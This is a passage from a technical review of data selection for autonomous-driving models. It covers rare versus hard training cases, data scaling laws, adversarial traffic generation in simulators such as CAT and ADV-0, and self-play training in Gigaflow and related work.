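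Choosing the vehicles with the largest predicted size worked even better on long vehicles, at 0.498, but gave a lower overall score than random selection. Objects can be unusual in ways other than length, so this is a risk for any coverage scheme that, unlike density-based selection, relies on a short list of rare categories.

A smaller experiment added human labels for 10% of the remaining pedestrians, chosen by combining density with the filter, and used a stronger program to label the rest. Average precision was 0.729, compared with 0.705 for random selection. On the rarest 5% of pedestrians, it was 0.060 compared with 0.038, so both detectors still missed most of them.

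### Two meanings of "hard"

Jiang and colleagues attribute their results to the difference between rare objects, which a detector learns to recognise from more examples, and hard objects, which stay ambiguous no matter how many examples the detector sees.

Bronstein and colleagues instead call a segment hard if planning software tended to crash or nearly crash in it. Their planner received the positions of other road users directly, so it never had to recognise anything from a few laser points. The recorded driver, either a person or a well-tested planner, had normally got through the same segment safely, so the planner could learn a good response from the recording. The hardest vehicles in the detection study also came with a correct answer, the human label, but the laser points did not contain enough information to work it out.

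The disagreement method's results suggest that the two findings are compatible. The method looks for objects with uncertain detections, which is a kind of difficulty. It scored slightly below random selection until the filter removed objects that were too distant or too sparse, and then it had the best score in the table. Difficulty may therefore be a useful guide if cases that more data could not fix are excluded first.

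Bronstein and colleagues did not select segments by rarity, and Jiang and colleagues did not test Bronstein's approach or measure driving. Rare objects were also harder to detect on average, so selecting for rarity overlaps with selecting for difficulty.

### Returns from more ordinary driving

Later studies have used more data and end-to-end models, which plan a path directly from sensor data. Their results support Bronstein and colleagues' finding, at least in closed-loop tests, that adding more data from ordinary driving soon brings little improvement.

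In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries. They measured the distance between the car's predicted position three seconds ahead and its recorded position. Doubling the data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours reduced this error from 0.936 to 0.912 metres, or 2.6%. They estimate that a further 1% reduction would take about 4,000 more hours, and a 5% reduction about 273,000. A model with a larger image network matched the 8,192-hour result with about 3,000 hours, so model size was part of the limit.

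In the data used by Naumann and colleagues, 91.8% of the driving was lane keeping, 5.2% was turns and 3% was lane changes. The model trained on all the data had an error of 0.88 metres for lane keeping, 1.54 metres for lane changes and 1.73 metres for turns. Lane changes also improved more slowly than lane keeping as the data grew. In a closed-loop test on two quiet highway scenarios, the distance driven before the car left the road stopped increasing after 256 hours of data, at around one kilometre. The study kept the mix of road and weather conditions constant and did not test which recordings were most valuable.

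Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, did change the mix. They had four million recorded demonstrations, about 30,000 hours. The gap between planned and recorded paths shrank in proportion to

(number of demonstrations)^(−0.188)

so doubling the data reduces the error by about 12%, and halving the error takes about 40 times the data. In closed-loop simulation, scores for navigation and efficiency kept rising steadily, but gains in safety and comfort slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations.

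The researchers then kept the total at two million and increased the share of two rare scenario types that the model handled badly, including joining a main road from a side road. Doubling the examples of these types reduced the error on them by 9.7% to 16.9%, and quadrupling them reduced it by 22.8% to 32.9%. A few hundred or a few thousand extra demonstrations of a rare scenario thus reduced the error on it about as much as doubling the whole dataset would be expected to reduce the error on the average scenario.

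*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites this experiment as evidence that adding rare scenarios works better than random sampling. But the two scenario types were both rare and hard, so the result supports selecting for either rarity or difficulty. The experiment also only compared planned paths with recordings, without letting the car drive.

Closed-loop performance may not always plateau as data grows. According to *DriveVLA-W0* (2025), Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo found in 2025 that prediction and planning errors keep falling as a power law in the amount of data. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* reports that the Waymo team's closed-loop results followed their open-loop results more closely than in earlier work.

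A different training method can also reduce the harm done by an unbalanced log. In most recorded driving, the car continues at its current speed. A policy can learn to do the same instead of reacting to the road, and then it brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes an open policy that first learns to interpret camera images and only later receives the car's speed. It trained on about 1,800 hours of public data and scored higher in the AlpaSim driving simulator than Nvidia's Alpamayo 1, which had trained on 80,000 hours of curated driving. The two models differ in many other ways, so the result is weak evidence about the value of Nvidia's curation, but it does show that good data selection is not the only way to get a better policy.

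### Selecting clips for end-to-end models

Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) make the most direct recent comparison in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*. They took a model that had won a 2024 driving competition, trained it on 1,000 random ten-second clips, then added clips from a pool of 31,539 and trained it again. A score from 0 to 100 measured how well the model's planned paths met nine criteria, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

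Uncertainty selection adds the clips for which the model spreads its probability over many possible paths. Diversity selection repeatedly adds the clip least similar to any clip already chosen, as measured by the model's internal features. It is a form of coverage because it does not use any measure of how well the model drives. The model scored 72.0 before any clips were added.

| Clips added | Random | Uncertainty | Diversity | Grouping and ranking |
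|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 72.8 | 70.8 | 76.3 | 77.4 |
| 1,000 | 75.8 | 71.1 | 80.5 | 81.7 |
| 4,000 | 80.4 | 73.5 | 83.6 | 84.3 |
| 8,000 | 82.3 | 75.6 | 84.5 | 85.0 |

Selecting 1,000 clips for diversity worked as well as selecting 4,000 at random. Adding up to 2,000 clips the model was uncertain about made it worse than adding none. This resembles Jiang and colleagues' result, and ambiguity may again be the cause. At a fork, a model can be unsure because both roads are reasonable, and training on more recordings of forks will not help it predict which one the driver wanted.

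Selecting clips by failure worked better than selecting them by uncertainty. In a smaller experiment, Dimlioglu and colleagues added the clips on which the model scored worst. Up to 800 clips, this worked about as well as their own method. With more clips, it did worse than their method but still clearly better than random selection. The first few hundred failures were therefore valuable, but beyond that the training data also needed variety.

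Their own method, grouping and ranking, uses both. It sorts the clips into groups, by city in the main experiment, and ranks the clips in each group by the model's score on them. Short trial runs then estimate the gain from adding n clips from group i:

gain = aᵢ(1 − e^(−n/τᵢ))

where aᵢ is the most that the group can contribute and τᵢ sets how slowly its gains level off. The program keeps adding a clip from whichever group promises the largest further gain. It took clips from Boston and Singapore first, then mostly from Pittsburgh, and turned to Las Vegas only after about 2,500 clips, when the gains from the other three cities were levelling off. This method estimates how much training can improve each group, which neither a failure rate nor a rarity score measures.

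The large leads over random selection may partly reflect the choice of test clips, which leave out trivial driving. The main pool includes it, so much of what random selection picks matters little for the test. In the smaller experiment, where the pool also left out trivial driving, diversity selection led random selection by only 0.3 to 1.1 points, compared with 2.2 to 4.6 in the main experiment. Grouping and ranking still led by 0.9 to 1.7 points.

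These results suggest that both 2022 findings still hold for end-to-end models, but the experiment is small by current standards, with less than 90 hours of driving in the whole pool. No published experiment has compared training on the hardest clips with training on an even spread of rare ones at fleet scale in a closed-loop test.

### Current practice

Developers in 2026 mostly combine the two kinds of selection, and many start with rarity because they can measure it before they have a policy to test. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) scores each element of a scene by

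log((N + α)/(n + α))

where N is the number of images, n is the number that contain the element, and α is a small constant that keeps extremely rare elements from dominating. An element that appears in one image in 1,000 scores about 6.9, and one that appears in every second image about 0.7.

*HelloWorld* (2026) selects clips to train a world model, which generates driving video rather than driving a car. In its raw fleet data, 82.8% of clips show a straight road. It keeps every clip that has at least one of 114 rare tags, such as tunnels, animals or standing water, or one of 14 more common tags for safety or interaction, such as cut-ins. This leaves about 498,000 clips, or 26.7% of the pool, and raises the share of sharp turns from 4.9% to 18.4%. *DriveWAM* (2026), which trains a driving model, keeps all the clips that score highly for rare events or interaction and half of the rest, so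 that ordinary driving stays well represented.

Hard cases tend to be used later in training, once there is a policy to test for failures. *FactorDrive* (2026) first trains a model by imitation and tests it on the whole training set. It then continues with reinforcement learning only on the samples that the model handles badly, which make up 31.3% of one public dataset and 4.8% of another. In the second dataset, nearly half of these samples scored zero.

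*AXE* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the same order in more detail. The team, from KAIST, a South Korean university, entered a closed-loop driving competition with about 2,000 clips and added 1,400 from a pool of 9,924. They divided driving into 240 categories by the car's acceleration, its turning and the road users nearby, and first added clips to the categories that had few. After training a first model, they looked for clips that resembled its failures. One of their methods selects clips unlike the existing training data, then picks those closest to the failures.

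Lim and colleagues also narrowed the data for reinforcement learning. They trained the policy on 2,202 simulated scenes, then on only the 894 in which it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. This excluded scenes that were already easy or may have been impossible. They did not train a version with 1,400 random clips, so nobody knows how much the careful selection contributed.

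## Adversarial traffic in driving simulators

A driving log contains only the dangerous situations that happened while someone was recording. A simulator can create more by changing the path of another vehicle in an ordinary recording. Several teams have compared training with these altered recordings to training on the originals, and the altered recordings have usually reduced crashes, even in ordinary traffic. None of the teams trained a policy on an even spread of rare cases.

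### Turning a recording into an attack

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, developed a method that later studies use as their benchmark. They took 500 scenes with complex interactions from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of recorded traffic, and loaded them into MetaDrive, a lightweight driving simulator. Each scene lasts nine seconds. The first second stays as recorded, and the attack changes one vehicle's path over the other eight. Each round of training has four steps:

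1. A network trained to predict traffic proposes 32 paths that the other vehicle might take, each with a probability.
2. The program compares each path with the policy's five most recent drives through the same scene and checks whether the two vehicles would overlap.
3. It scores the paths and replays the scene with the highest-scoring one in place of the recorded path.
4. The policy drives through the altered scene, and the training algorithm adjusts it. The new drive replaces the oldest of the five, so later attacks reflect what the policy has learned.

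The score of a path is

P(path) × sum of [P(drive) × 0.99^k]

where the sum covers the recent drives that the path would hit, P(drive) is how likely the policy was to drive that way, and k is the time step of the collision, at ten steps a second. Suppose that two paths would each hit all the recent drives, and that the drives' probabilities add up to 1. A cut-in with a probability of 20% that causes a crash after three seconds scores about 0.15. A wild swerve with a probability of 1% that causes one after a single second scores about 0.009. A path that hits nothing scores zero, however likely it is.

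Computing an attack by comparing paths with past drives takes about three seconds, versus two and a half minutes for STRIVE, an earlier method. This speed matters because training needs thousands of attacks. But the comparison doesn't account for the car's reaction to the new path, so some attacks fail because the car brakes. In 100 test scenes, the attacks caused a crash 91% of the time when the car repeated its recorded path, but 69% of the time when a trained policy was driving.

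Zhang and colleagues trained policies on 400 scenes in four ways and tested them on the other 100. The program generated the "fixed attacks" before training, against the recorded car. The rule-based attacks overwrite the other vehicle's path without using a traffic model. In the attack test, each policy faced new CAT attacks aimed at its own driving.

| Training | Crashes, recorded traffic | Route completed | Crashes, under attack | Route completed |
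|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 19.9% | 72.9% | 43.3% | 63.5% |
| Rule-based attacks | 15.6% | 62.4% | 30.3% | 56.7% |
| Fixed attacks | 17.2% | 68.9% | 37.0% | 63.5% |
| CAT | 13.4% | 72.5% | 28.2% | 67.6% |

CAT reduced crashes in ordinary traffic by about a third, and the car still covered as much of its route. Fixed attacks helped less, which suggests that hard cases need to change as the policy improves. The rule-based attacks also reduced crashes, but the policy became overcautious and completed ten percentage points less of its route.

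### Adapting to one attacker

CAT's attacks are not always realistic. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, gave generated paths a penalty for crossing lines on the road. CAT's paths had an average penalty of 9.1, compared with 1.1 for the most aggressive setting of their own method, SAGE. SAGE trains two versions of a path generator, one that favours harm and one that favours realism, and blends their network weights:

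(1 − λ) × realistic version + λ × harmful version

A designer can therefore set the attack strength with a single number, λ. During training, λ and the share of scenes with an attack both rise gradually, so the policy first learns to drive in mostly normal traffic.

Nie and colleagues then tested each policy against the other methods' attacks as well as its own. The table shows collision rates.

| Training | SAGE attacks | CAT attacks | Rule-based attacks |
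|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 44% | 45.4% | 46.1% |
| Rule-based attacks | 33% | 34.8% | 29.3% |
| CAT | 37% | 29.8% | 38.9% |
| SAGE | 31% | 30.7% | 33.4% |

In each column, the policy trained on that kind of attack crashed least, although some of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance. Training on any of the attacks also gave some protection against the other two, whereas Vinitsky and colleagues had found that policies for simulated robots did very badly against unfamiliar adversaries.

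Crash rates alone make CAT look better than it was in this study. Under SAGE's attacks, the CAT-trained policy drove about a fifth slower than the policy trained only on recorded traffic and completed 58% of its route, compared with 62%. Its total reward, which it was trained to maximise, was also lower, at 37.7 against 41.3.

### An attacker that lowers the whole return

Researchers who had worked on SAGE later developed ADV-0, which they present in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*. CAT looks only for collisions, while ADV-0's attacker tries to minimise the driving policy's total reward. In ADV-0's experiments, the car earns a point for each metre of progress, a small bonus for speed and 10 points for reaching its destination, and loses 10 points each for crashing and leaving the road. The attacker can therefore also succeed by forcing the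 car off the road or holding it up at a junction.

As in CAT, a traffic model proposes 32 paths, and the program checks them against the policy's last five drives through the scene. It estimates the return from geometry alone, by adding up the car's progress until a collision, an exit from the road or the destination. It then picks a path at random, with lower returns making a path more likely:

P(path k) = exp(−Jₖ/τ) ÷ sum of exp(−Jⱼ/τ) over all 32 paths

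Here Jₖ is the estimated return if the other vehicle takes path k, and τ is the temperature. This is a practical version of the formula that reweights traffic between the average and the worst case.

To check the shortcut, the researchers ran 12,800 candidate attacks in the full simulator against policies at different stages of training. The estimate picked the most harmful of the 32 paths 61% of the time, and that path was among its top four 84% of the time. They also compared the chosen attacks with attacks selected only for collisions:

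| Attack chosen by | Crashes | Other failures | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 31% | 7% | 43.2 |
| Likelihood of collision | 57% | 8% | 34.6 |
| Estimated return | 51% | 21% | 29.9 |

Targeting the return caused slightly fewer crashes but did more harm overall, because it found many failures that a search for collisions misses.

The second difference from CAT is that the path generator itself keeps learning. As the policy improves, its remaining failures involve behaviour that the original traffic model considers unlikely and seldom proposes. ADV-0 therefore trains the generator on pairs of its own paths, labelling the one with the lower estimated return as preferred. It keeps a pair only if the returns differ by more than 5 points and the paths are more than two metres apart. For a preferred path w and a less harmful path l, the training loss is

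−log σ( τ · [ log(G(w)/G₀(w)) − log(G(l)/G₀(l)) ] )

where G is the probability that the current generator gives a path, G₀ is the probability under the original traffic model, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the generator shifts probability from l to w, relative to the original model. Developers of language models use the same formula, called direct preference optimisation, to train on people's choices between two answers. In ADV-0, the estimated return takes the place of the human judge.

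Training alternates between the generator and the policy, with one generator update for every five policy updates. The updates raised the share of proposed attack paths in the rarest groups from 14% to 25%, while the policy's collision rate under attack rose from 36.3% to 40.7%. "Rare" here refers only to the movements of one vehicle within a recorded scene.

### Crash rates with and without attacks

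The researchers trained policies with six reinforcement learning algorithms, using five random seeds for each, again on 400 recorded scenes. They tested the policies on 100 other scenes, once with the recorded traffic and once with each of four kinds of attack. The table shows average crash rates and, in the last column, the average share of the route completed.

| Training | Recorded traffic | ADV-0 attacks | CAT attacks | SAGE attacks | Rule-based attacks | Average | Route completed |
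|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 20.9% | 37.4% | 36.8% | 33.9% | 31.0% | 32.0% | 64.4% |
| Rule-based attacks | 20.1% | 33.1% | 31.1% | 31.2% | 27.9% | 28.7% | 65.0% |
| CAT | 18.3% | 33.2% | 31.3% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 27.9% | 67.6% |
| ADV-0 with a fixed generator | 16.7% | 31.7% | 29.9% | 27.0% | 23.9% | 25.8% | 68.3% |
| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 28.9% | 27.1% | 26.3% | 21.7% | 24.0% | 71.0% |

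ADV-0 had the lowest crash rate in every test, including those with attacks from other methods, so its advantage does not come only from training against its own attacker. Its policies also completed more of their routes, so they did not avoid crashes simply by driving less of the route. ADV-0 made most of its improvement over CAT with a fixed generator, before any preference learning. Both versions of ADV-0 differ from CAT mainly in the attacker's objective, so that difference probably accounts for much of the gain.

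Four of the five tests involve attacks, so the overall average mostly measures resistance to attacks. The crash rate on recorded traffic, which fell from 20.9% to 15.9%, is a better measure of ordinary driving. That drop amounts to five of the 100 test scenes, and its size depended heavily on the learning algorithm. The crash rate fell from 21.7% to 13.0% with SAC, one of the six algorithms, but only from 18.0% to 17.7% with GRPO, a change well within the variation between seeds.

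In a separate experiment with a single algorithm, the researchers trained the generator once, against the initial policy, and then froze it. The resulting policy crashed in 37.8% of scenes on average, compared with 34.4% for training on recorded traffic and 25.5% for the full method. Training on outdated hard cases therefore led to more crashes than training on recorded traffic, although the policy also completed more of its route. The paper gives only averages for this experiment, so the difference between 37.8% and 34.4% may not be reliable.

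### Rare events from real logs

Generated attacks may not resemble the dangers that cars meet on real roads. The ADV-0 researchers therefore searched the Waymo dataset for real events and built a test set of 500 segments that the policies had not seen in training. They defined four categories:

- In 7.4% of the segments, the time to collision fell below 0.4 seconds. This is the time until two road users would collide if neither changed speed or direction.
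- In 3.4%, one road user crossed a spot less than a second after another had left it.
- In 3.2%, a vehicle braked harder than 4 metres per second squared or changed its acceleration very abruptly.
- In 5.2%, the movements belonged to the two least common of ten groups, which a clustering algorithm had formed from features such as speed and curvature.

If these percentages are shares of the 500 segments, each category contains only about 16 to 37 cases. The reported near-miss rates are consistent with this. For example, the first category's rate of 81.08% matches 30 out of 37.

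The table shows results averaged over the four categories, from simulations in which other vehicles could react to the car. A near miss is a segment in which the car came within half a metre of another road user, or within a second of a collision, but did not crash. The third column gives the share of time in which the car could have avoided a crash only by braking harder than 6 metres per second squared.

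| Training | Near misses | Emergency braking needed | Average smallest time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 89.5% | 69.7% | 0.59 s |
| CAT | 83.0% | 44.8% | 0.83 s |
| Rule-based attacks | 74.5% | 48.8% | 0.86 s |
| ADV-0 | 63.5% | 33.7% | 0.99 s |

The paper does not report the crash rate for this test. A crash doesn't count as a near miss, so a policy can lower its near-miss rate by crashing instead. But ADV-0 also does better on the other two measures, so crashes are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

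Three of the four categories contain dangerous or abrupt events, which an adversary's cases should resemble. The fourth is the most relevant to the debate over rare and hard cases, because the clustering algorithm selected it for rarity alone. In that category, the near-miss rate was 58.6% after training with ADV-0 and 81.5% after training on recorded traffic. This is some evidence that training on hard cases also helps with rare ones, though it comes from perhaps 26 segments. A policy trained on other examples from the same rare groups might have done even better.

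### How often to pick the worst case

ADV-0 also varied the temperature. Near zero, the attacker always picks the path with the lowest estimated return, and at 5.0 its choice is close to random. Both settings gave worse policies than a temperature of 0.1, which favours harmful paths but still varies them.

Suppose the 32 paths have returns evenly spaced between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 0.1, the attacker picks the worst path 28% of the time and one of the seven worst about 90% of the time. At 5.0, it picks the worst path 3.4% of the time, compared with 3.1% for a random choice. On the raw reward scale, where a crash deducts 10 points, an attacker at a temperature of 0.1 would nearly always choose a crash over a safe pass.

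This is the most direct evidence in driving on whether to train on the worst cases or on random ones, because the experiment varied only the rule for choosing among the paths. According to *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, always choosing the worst path probably overwhelms the policy before it has learned general skills, while nearly random choices do not expose its weaknesses consistently enough. Similarly, in Ren and Majumdar's pendulum experiment, moderately altered images helped and strongly altered ones did harm.

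The paper presents these results as a graph, without exact figures, so it is hard to judge how much the temperature matters. The random end of the scale is also a weak version of broad coverage, because it varies the path of one vehicle in the same 400 scenes and adds no debris, animals or construction zones. The experiment supports a mixture of harmful and varied attacks over either extreme, but it does not compare such attacks to a wide range of rare events.

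### A guarantee that is too loose to use

ADV-0 comes with a mathematical bound on how well a policy trained against the attacker will do in real traffic:

real return ≥ return under attack − [√2 · γ · V / (1 − γ)] · √D

V is the largest total reward that the policy could collect, and D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the attacker's paths and those of the original traffic model. The discount on future rewards, γ, was 0.99 in the experiments, so the factor in front of √D is

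1.414 × 0.99 × V ÷ 0.01 ≈ 140 V

A penalty factor of 140 times the maximum value, V, makes the bound meaningless unless D is tiny. D would have to be less than about 0.00005 just to keep the penalty below V. The paper lists a divergence of 0.27 after two million training steps. If that is the D in the formula, the penalty is about 73 times V, and the bound guarantees only that the real return is above a large negative number that it could never fall to anyway.

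A more basic problem is that the bound does not support choosing adversarial training over training on ordinary traffic, because the penalty disappears when the attacker changes nothing. The proof also assumes that the original traffic model closely matches real traffic. If it did, training on that model's traffic would optimise the real return directly. The curse of rarity is a better theoretical argument for attacks.

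### Hard cases for planners that use cameras

The policies in these experiments used simulated lidar and no camera images. *Driving in Corner Case* (Geng, Du and colleagues, 2025) combined a similar attack with computer-generated camera images to test two end-to-end planners, UniAD and VAD. Both planners did much worse under attack, but the study did not retrain them.

In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) trained planners on dangerous scenes that look like real camera footage. They rebuilt 53 ordinary recorded scenes as editable 3D models. A program then picks a vehicle in the scene and plans a path for it that would hit the recording car if that car drove as it originally did. The program also computes a way for the recording car to escape by swerving or braking, and discards the scene if it can't find one, which keeps unsolvable scenarios out of the training data. The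 escape gives the planner an example to imitate where no human driver has supplied one.

The attacks target the recorded drive and are not adjusted to the planner's weaknesses, so they resemble the fixed attacks in the CAT study. Theocharous and colleagues retrained UniAD and another planner, SparseDrive, on 100 of these dangerous scenes and 100 ordinary ones. They then tested each version in 2,000 closed-loop runs in NeuroNCAP, a separate simulator that puts planners on a collision course.

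| Planner | Crashes before | Crashes after | Distance from reference path before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 66.7% | 65.2% | 16.77 m | 1.99 m |
| SparseDrive | 52.7% | 28.2% | 1.97 m | 2.39 m |

The last two columns come from an open-loop test on 20 other dangerous scenes. They show how far the planned position three seconds ahead was from the computed escape path. UniAD improved greatly on this measure but crashed almost as often as before when it had to drive. SparseDrive's planned paths were further from the reference, yet its crash rate nearly halved, so someone judging only by the open-loop distances would have picked the wrong planner as the success.

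The difference may come from how the planners represent their options. SparseDrive chooses from a set of 18 typical paths, and Theocharous and colleagues added nine evasive ones before retraining it. UniAD has no such set. With the extra paths but no retraining, SparseDrive's crash rate rose to 57.0%. The researchers did not test whether the set of paths explains the gap between the two planners.

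Retraining may also have made SparseDrive worse at normal driving. On ordinary recorded scenes, its planned position three seconds ahead was 1.62 metres from the real one after retraining, compared with 0.95 metres before. This may matter little on the road, since open-loop distances poorly predicted crashes in the dangerous scenes, but the study has no closed-loop test in ordinary traffic. The 28.2% probably also overstates the improvement somewhat, because performance in closed-loop tests peaked after two of the five rounds of retraining and then got worse, and the team reported results from the best version.

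### The missing comparison group

These studies compare adversarial training with training on recorded traffic or other kinds of attack, or with the same planner before retraining. None includes a comparison planner trained on a curated set of rare cases. The results show that hard cases can beat natural sampling, as theory predicts, but they do not show whether broad coverage of rare cases would have done as well.

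Some of the benefit may also come from variety. The ADV-0 policies trained for up to a million steps, and a scene lasts at most 90 steps. A policy trained for the full million steps on the 400 recorded scenes drives through each one at least about 28 times, and the other vehicles move identically every time. An attacker produces new movements on each visit, which should help even if they are no harder than the recorded ones. Variety alone is unlikely to explain the whole gain, though, because the high-temperature runs, which partly control for it, did worse than the runs at a temperature of 0.1.

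A better comparison would be fairly easy to run. ADV-0 already includes rules for finding four kinds of rare or dangerous event in the Waymo data. Researchers could apply the same rules to a separate part of the dataset, train a policy for the same number of steps on an even mix of the events found, and test it on the same 500 segments. To separate rarity from difficulty, they would need more categories like the fourth, which doesn't depend on how dangerous an event is.

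Even if the attacker clearly won that experiment, the result might not apply to a company's fleet, because the policies in these studies drive poorly. The best ones in the ADV-0 study crashed in 15.9% of nine-second scenes with recorded traffic, or about once a minute. The simulator causes some of those crashes, because a replayed vehicle does not brake when the car ahead is slower than the one in the recording. The scenes were also more complex than average. Even so, the policies did far worse than the cars in California's 2021 reports, which had roughly one disengagement per 600,000 segments of similar length.

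The share of useful cases among the hardest ones probably shrinks as driving policies improve. A policy that crashes once a minute has many weaknesses that better driving could fix, so an attacker finds them easily. When few of these weaknesses remain, as in a policy that is ready for the road, an attacker that looks only for low returns will find more crashes that no driver could have avoided, because neither CAT nor ADV-0 checks whether a crash was avoidable. No published experiment with these methods has measured how fast the share of useful cases shrinks.

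## Driving policies trained by self-play in randomised traffic

In self-play, one policy drives every vehicle in a simulated scene and learns from what happens to all of them. Each copy tries to reach its own destination without crashing. Difficult encounters still arise, for example when two cars meet on a narrow street, but no driver is rewarded for causing a collision. (Asymmetric self-play differs by adding a teacher that sets difficult situations.) The surrounding traffic also drives better as the policy improves. If the designer varies the roads, vehicles and driving styles as well, the policy gets broad experience without a search for its weak spots.

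### What Gigaflow randomises

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy without any human driving data. They used Gigaflow, a simulator they built at Apple, which runs 38,400 worlds at once with up to 150 road users in each. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes just under ten days on one machine with eight graphics cards. At the reported cost of under $5 per million kilometres, a full run costs less than $8,000.

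Gigaflow draws most features of a scene at random:

- The roads come from 128 stretched, sheared or mirrored versions of eight synthetic maps, taken from the driving simulator CARLA.
- Vehicles start at random positions and head for random destinations.
- Road users are between 0.8 and 7 metres long, and they differ in how strongly they respond to throttle and steering. The smallest take up about as much room as a pedestrian.
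- Traffic lights change at random intervals, and in a fifth of episodes they are all off.
- Up to 5% of drivers sometimes fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes brake sharply for no reason.

Driving styles vary through the reward. Each driver has its own weights for comfort, staying in lane, obeying red lights and so on. The penalty for a collision, for example, is

α + 0.1 × speed

with α drawn between 0 and 3 for each driver. Drivers with a low α take more risks. Some drivers run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. The policy receives the weights of the car it is driving but not those of the others, so it has to cope with drivers whose habits it can't know in advance. For testing, the researchers set cautious weights without retraining.

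None of these random choices depends on how well the policy drives, but a later step in training does. A second network predicts how much reward will follow from each position, and the "advantage" of an action measures how much better or worse it turned out than predicted. The algorithm discards every moment whose advantage is smaller in size than 1% of the recent maximum. This removes about 80% of the data, most of it routine driving. Liu and Feng's analysis of the curse of rarity recommends something similar. In a test with about 30% of the computation used for the full training run, a policy trained without this filter levelled off at a much lower score on one CARLA benchmark and ran out of time on up to 5% of its goals.

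Gigaflow combines broad random coverage with a focus on moments the policy has not yet mastered. Its filter keeps moments that went better than expected as well as those that went worse, so near misses that the policy handled well stay in the training data alongside crashes.

### Benchmarks and the three million kilometres

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on three outside benchmarks without training it on any of the benchmarks' scenarios. The scores run from 0 to 100, and the team devised its own Waymax score by combining progress, collisions and leaving the road.

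| Benchmark | Best earlier result | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan, recorded city scenes with simulated traffic | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| CARLA, long routes with staged hazards | 83 | 92 |
| Waymax, 44,097 recorded Waymo scenes with simulated traffic | 94.3 | 99.2 |

The CARLA result is less independent than the others, because the policy had trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps. CARLA is also the only one of the three with staged rare events, such as a pedestrian running into the road. Pedestrians and cyclists darting off the pavement caused 20% of the policy's recorded faults there. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues blame the benchmark because these pedestrians don't react to a car that is trying to avoid them, though a child chasing a ball may not react either. In self-play, the small road users run the same policy as the cars and mostly try to avoid collisions, which may be why the policy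 was unprepared for people who don't.

The paper's best-known figure is an average of more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents, which include any collision or departure from the road. The test ran in Gigaflow itself, with 50 copies of the policy all set to drive cautiously. The researchers removed the random noise in the vehicles' movements, restored normal traffic lights, made each vehicle look slightly larger to the others, and let the policy make 15 decisions a second instead of about three. For reference, the paper cites an average of about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for American drivers, but those drivers share the road with drunk, distracted and impatient people.

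The Waymax results give a better idea of how the policy drives among cars that aren't copies of itself. It had 187 collisions in about 98 hours of driving, or about one every half hour. The researchers reviewed all of them and judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault, since most of the others began with vehicles already overlapping or with a simulated car swerving into the policy's car. Those five alone amount to about one every 20 hours, compared with one incident in 17.5 years when the policy drove among cautious copies of itself.

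### A smaller attempt in Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), of the University of Tartu in Estonia, want to put a self-play policy on the road in their city. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, they trained two policies on a detailed map of Tartu with similar randomisation. These policies scored between 17 and 30 on three sets of CARLA routes where Gigaflow scored between 92 and 99. In Waymax, the better policy collided in 2.2% of scenes, compared with 0.43% for Gigaflow.

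The study did not replicate Gigaflow exactly. Its networks were about a tenth the size, and they trained on 57 and 630 years of driving instead of 9,500. They had also never seen CARLA's maps. The study's most useful part is its analysis of failures, which it traces largely to the reward and to differences between the training simulator and the tests.

The Tartu map doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, so the team gave no penalty for driving past either one. To see what the policy had learned about these signs, they set up 63 encounters in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. None ended in a crash, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of them. Hiding the lines that mark where the side-road car should yield changed the outcome of only one encounter. The policy had learned to avoid the other car without learning who has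 priority. It had also learned a way around the penalty for running red lights. In 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the team reviewed, the car drove around the stop line through the oncoming lane, where the simulator gave no penalty.

Self-play also taught the policy to rely on other drivers. Almost half of the collisions late in training involved a driver with a very low collision penalty, although only about a fifth of all pairs of vehicles would include one. Sisask and colleagues suggest that avoiding a crash takes cooperation, which limits how well a careful driver can avoid a careless one. More random scenes of the same kind would probably not fix the problems with priority rules or the loophole, because the reward would still not penalise those mistakes.

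### Building rare scenes into the simulator

Gigaflow varies behaviour widely, but its streets contain little besides moving road users and stationary boxes. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator from the company Applied Intuition that deliberately adds rare situations. It fills real road maps with construction zones, groups of crashed cars, debris, parked lorries and buses, and pedestrians who cross away from crossings, in a mixture that changes from scene to scene. It also randomises vehicle sizes, dynamics and rewards, much as Gigaflow does. Of the driving experiments discussed so far, this comes closest to coverage sampling. Like Gigaflow, TerraZero then trains more on the stretches of driving with larger surprises.

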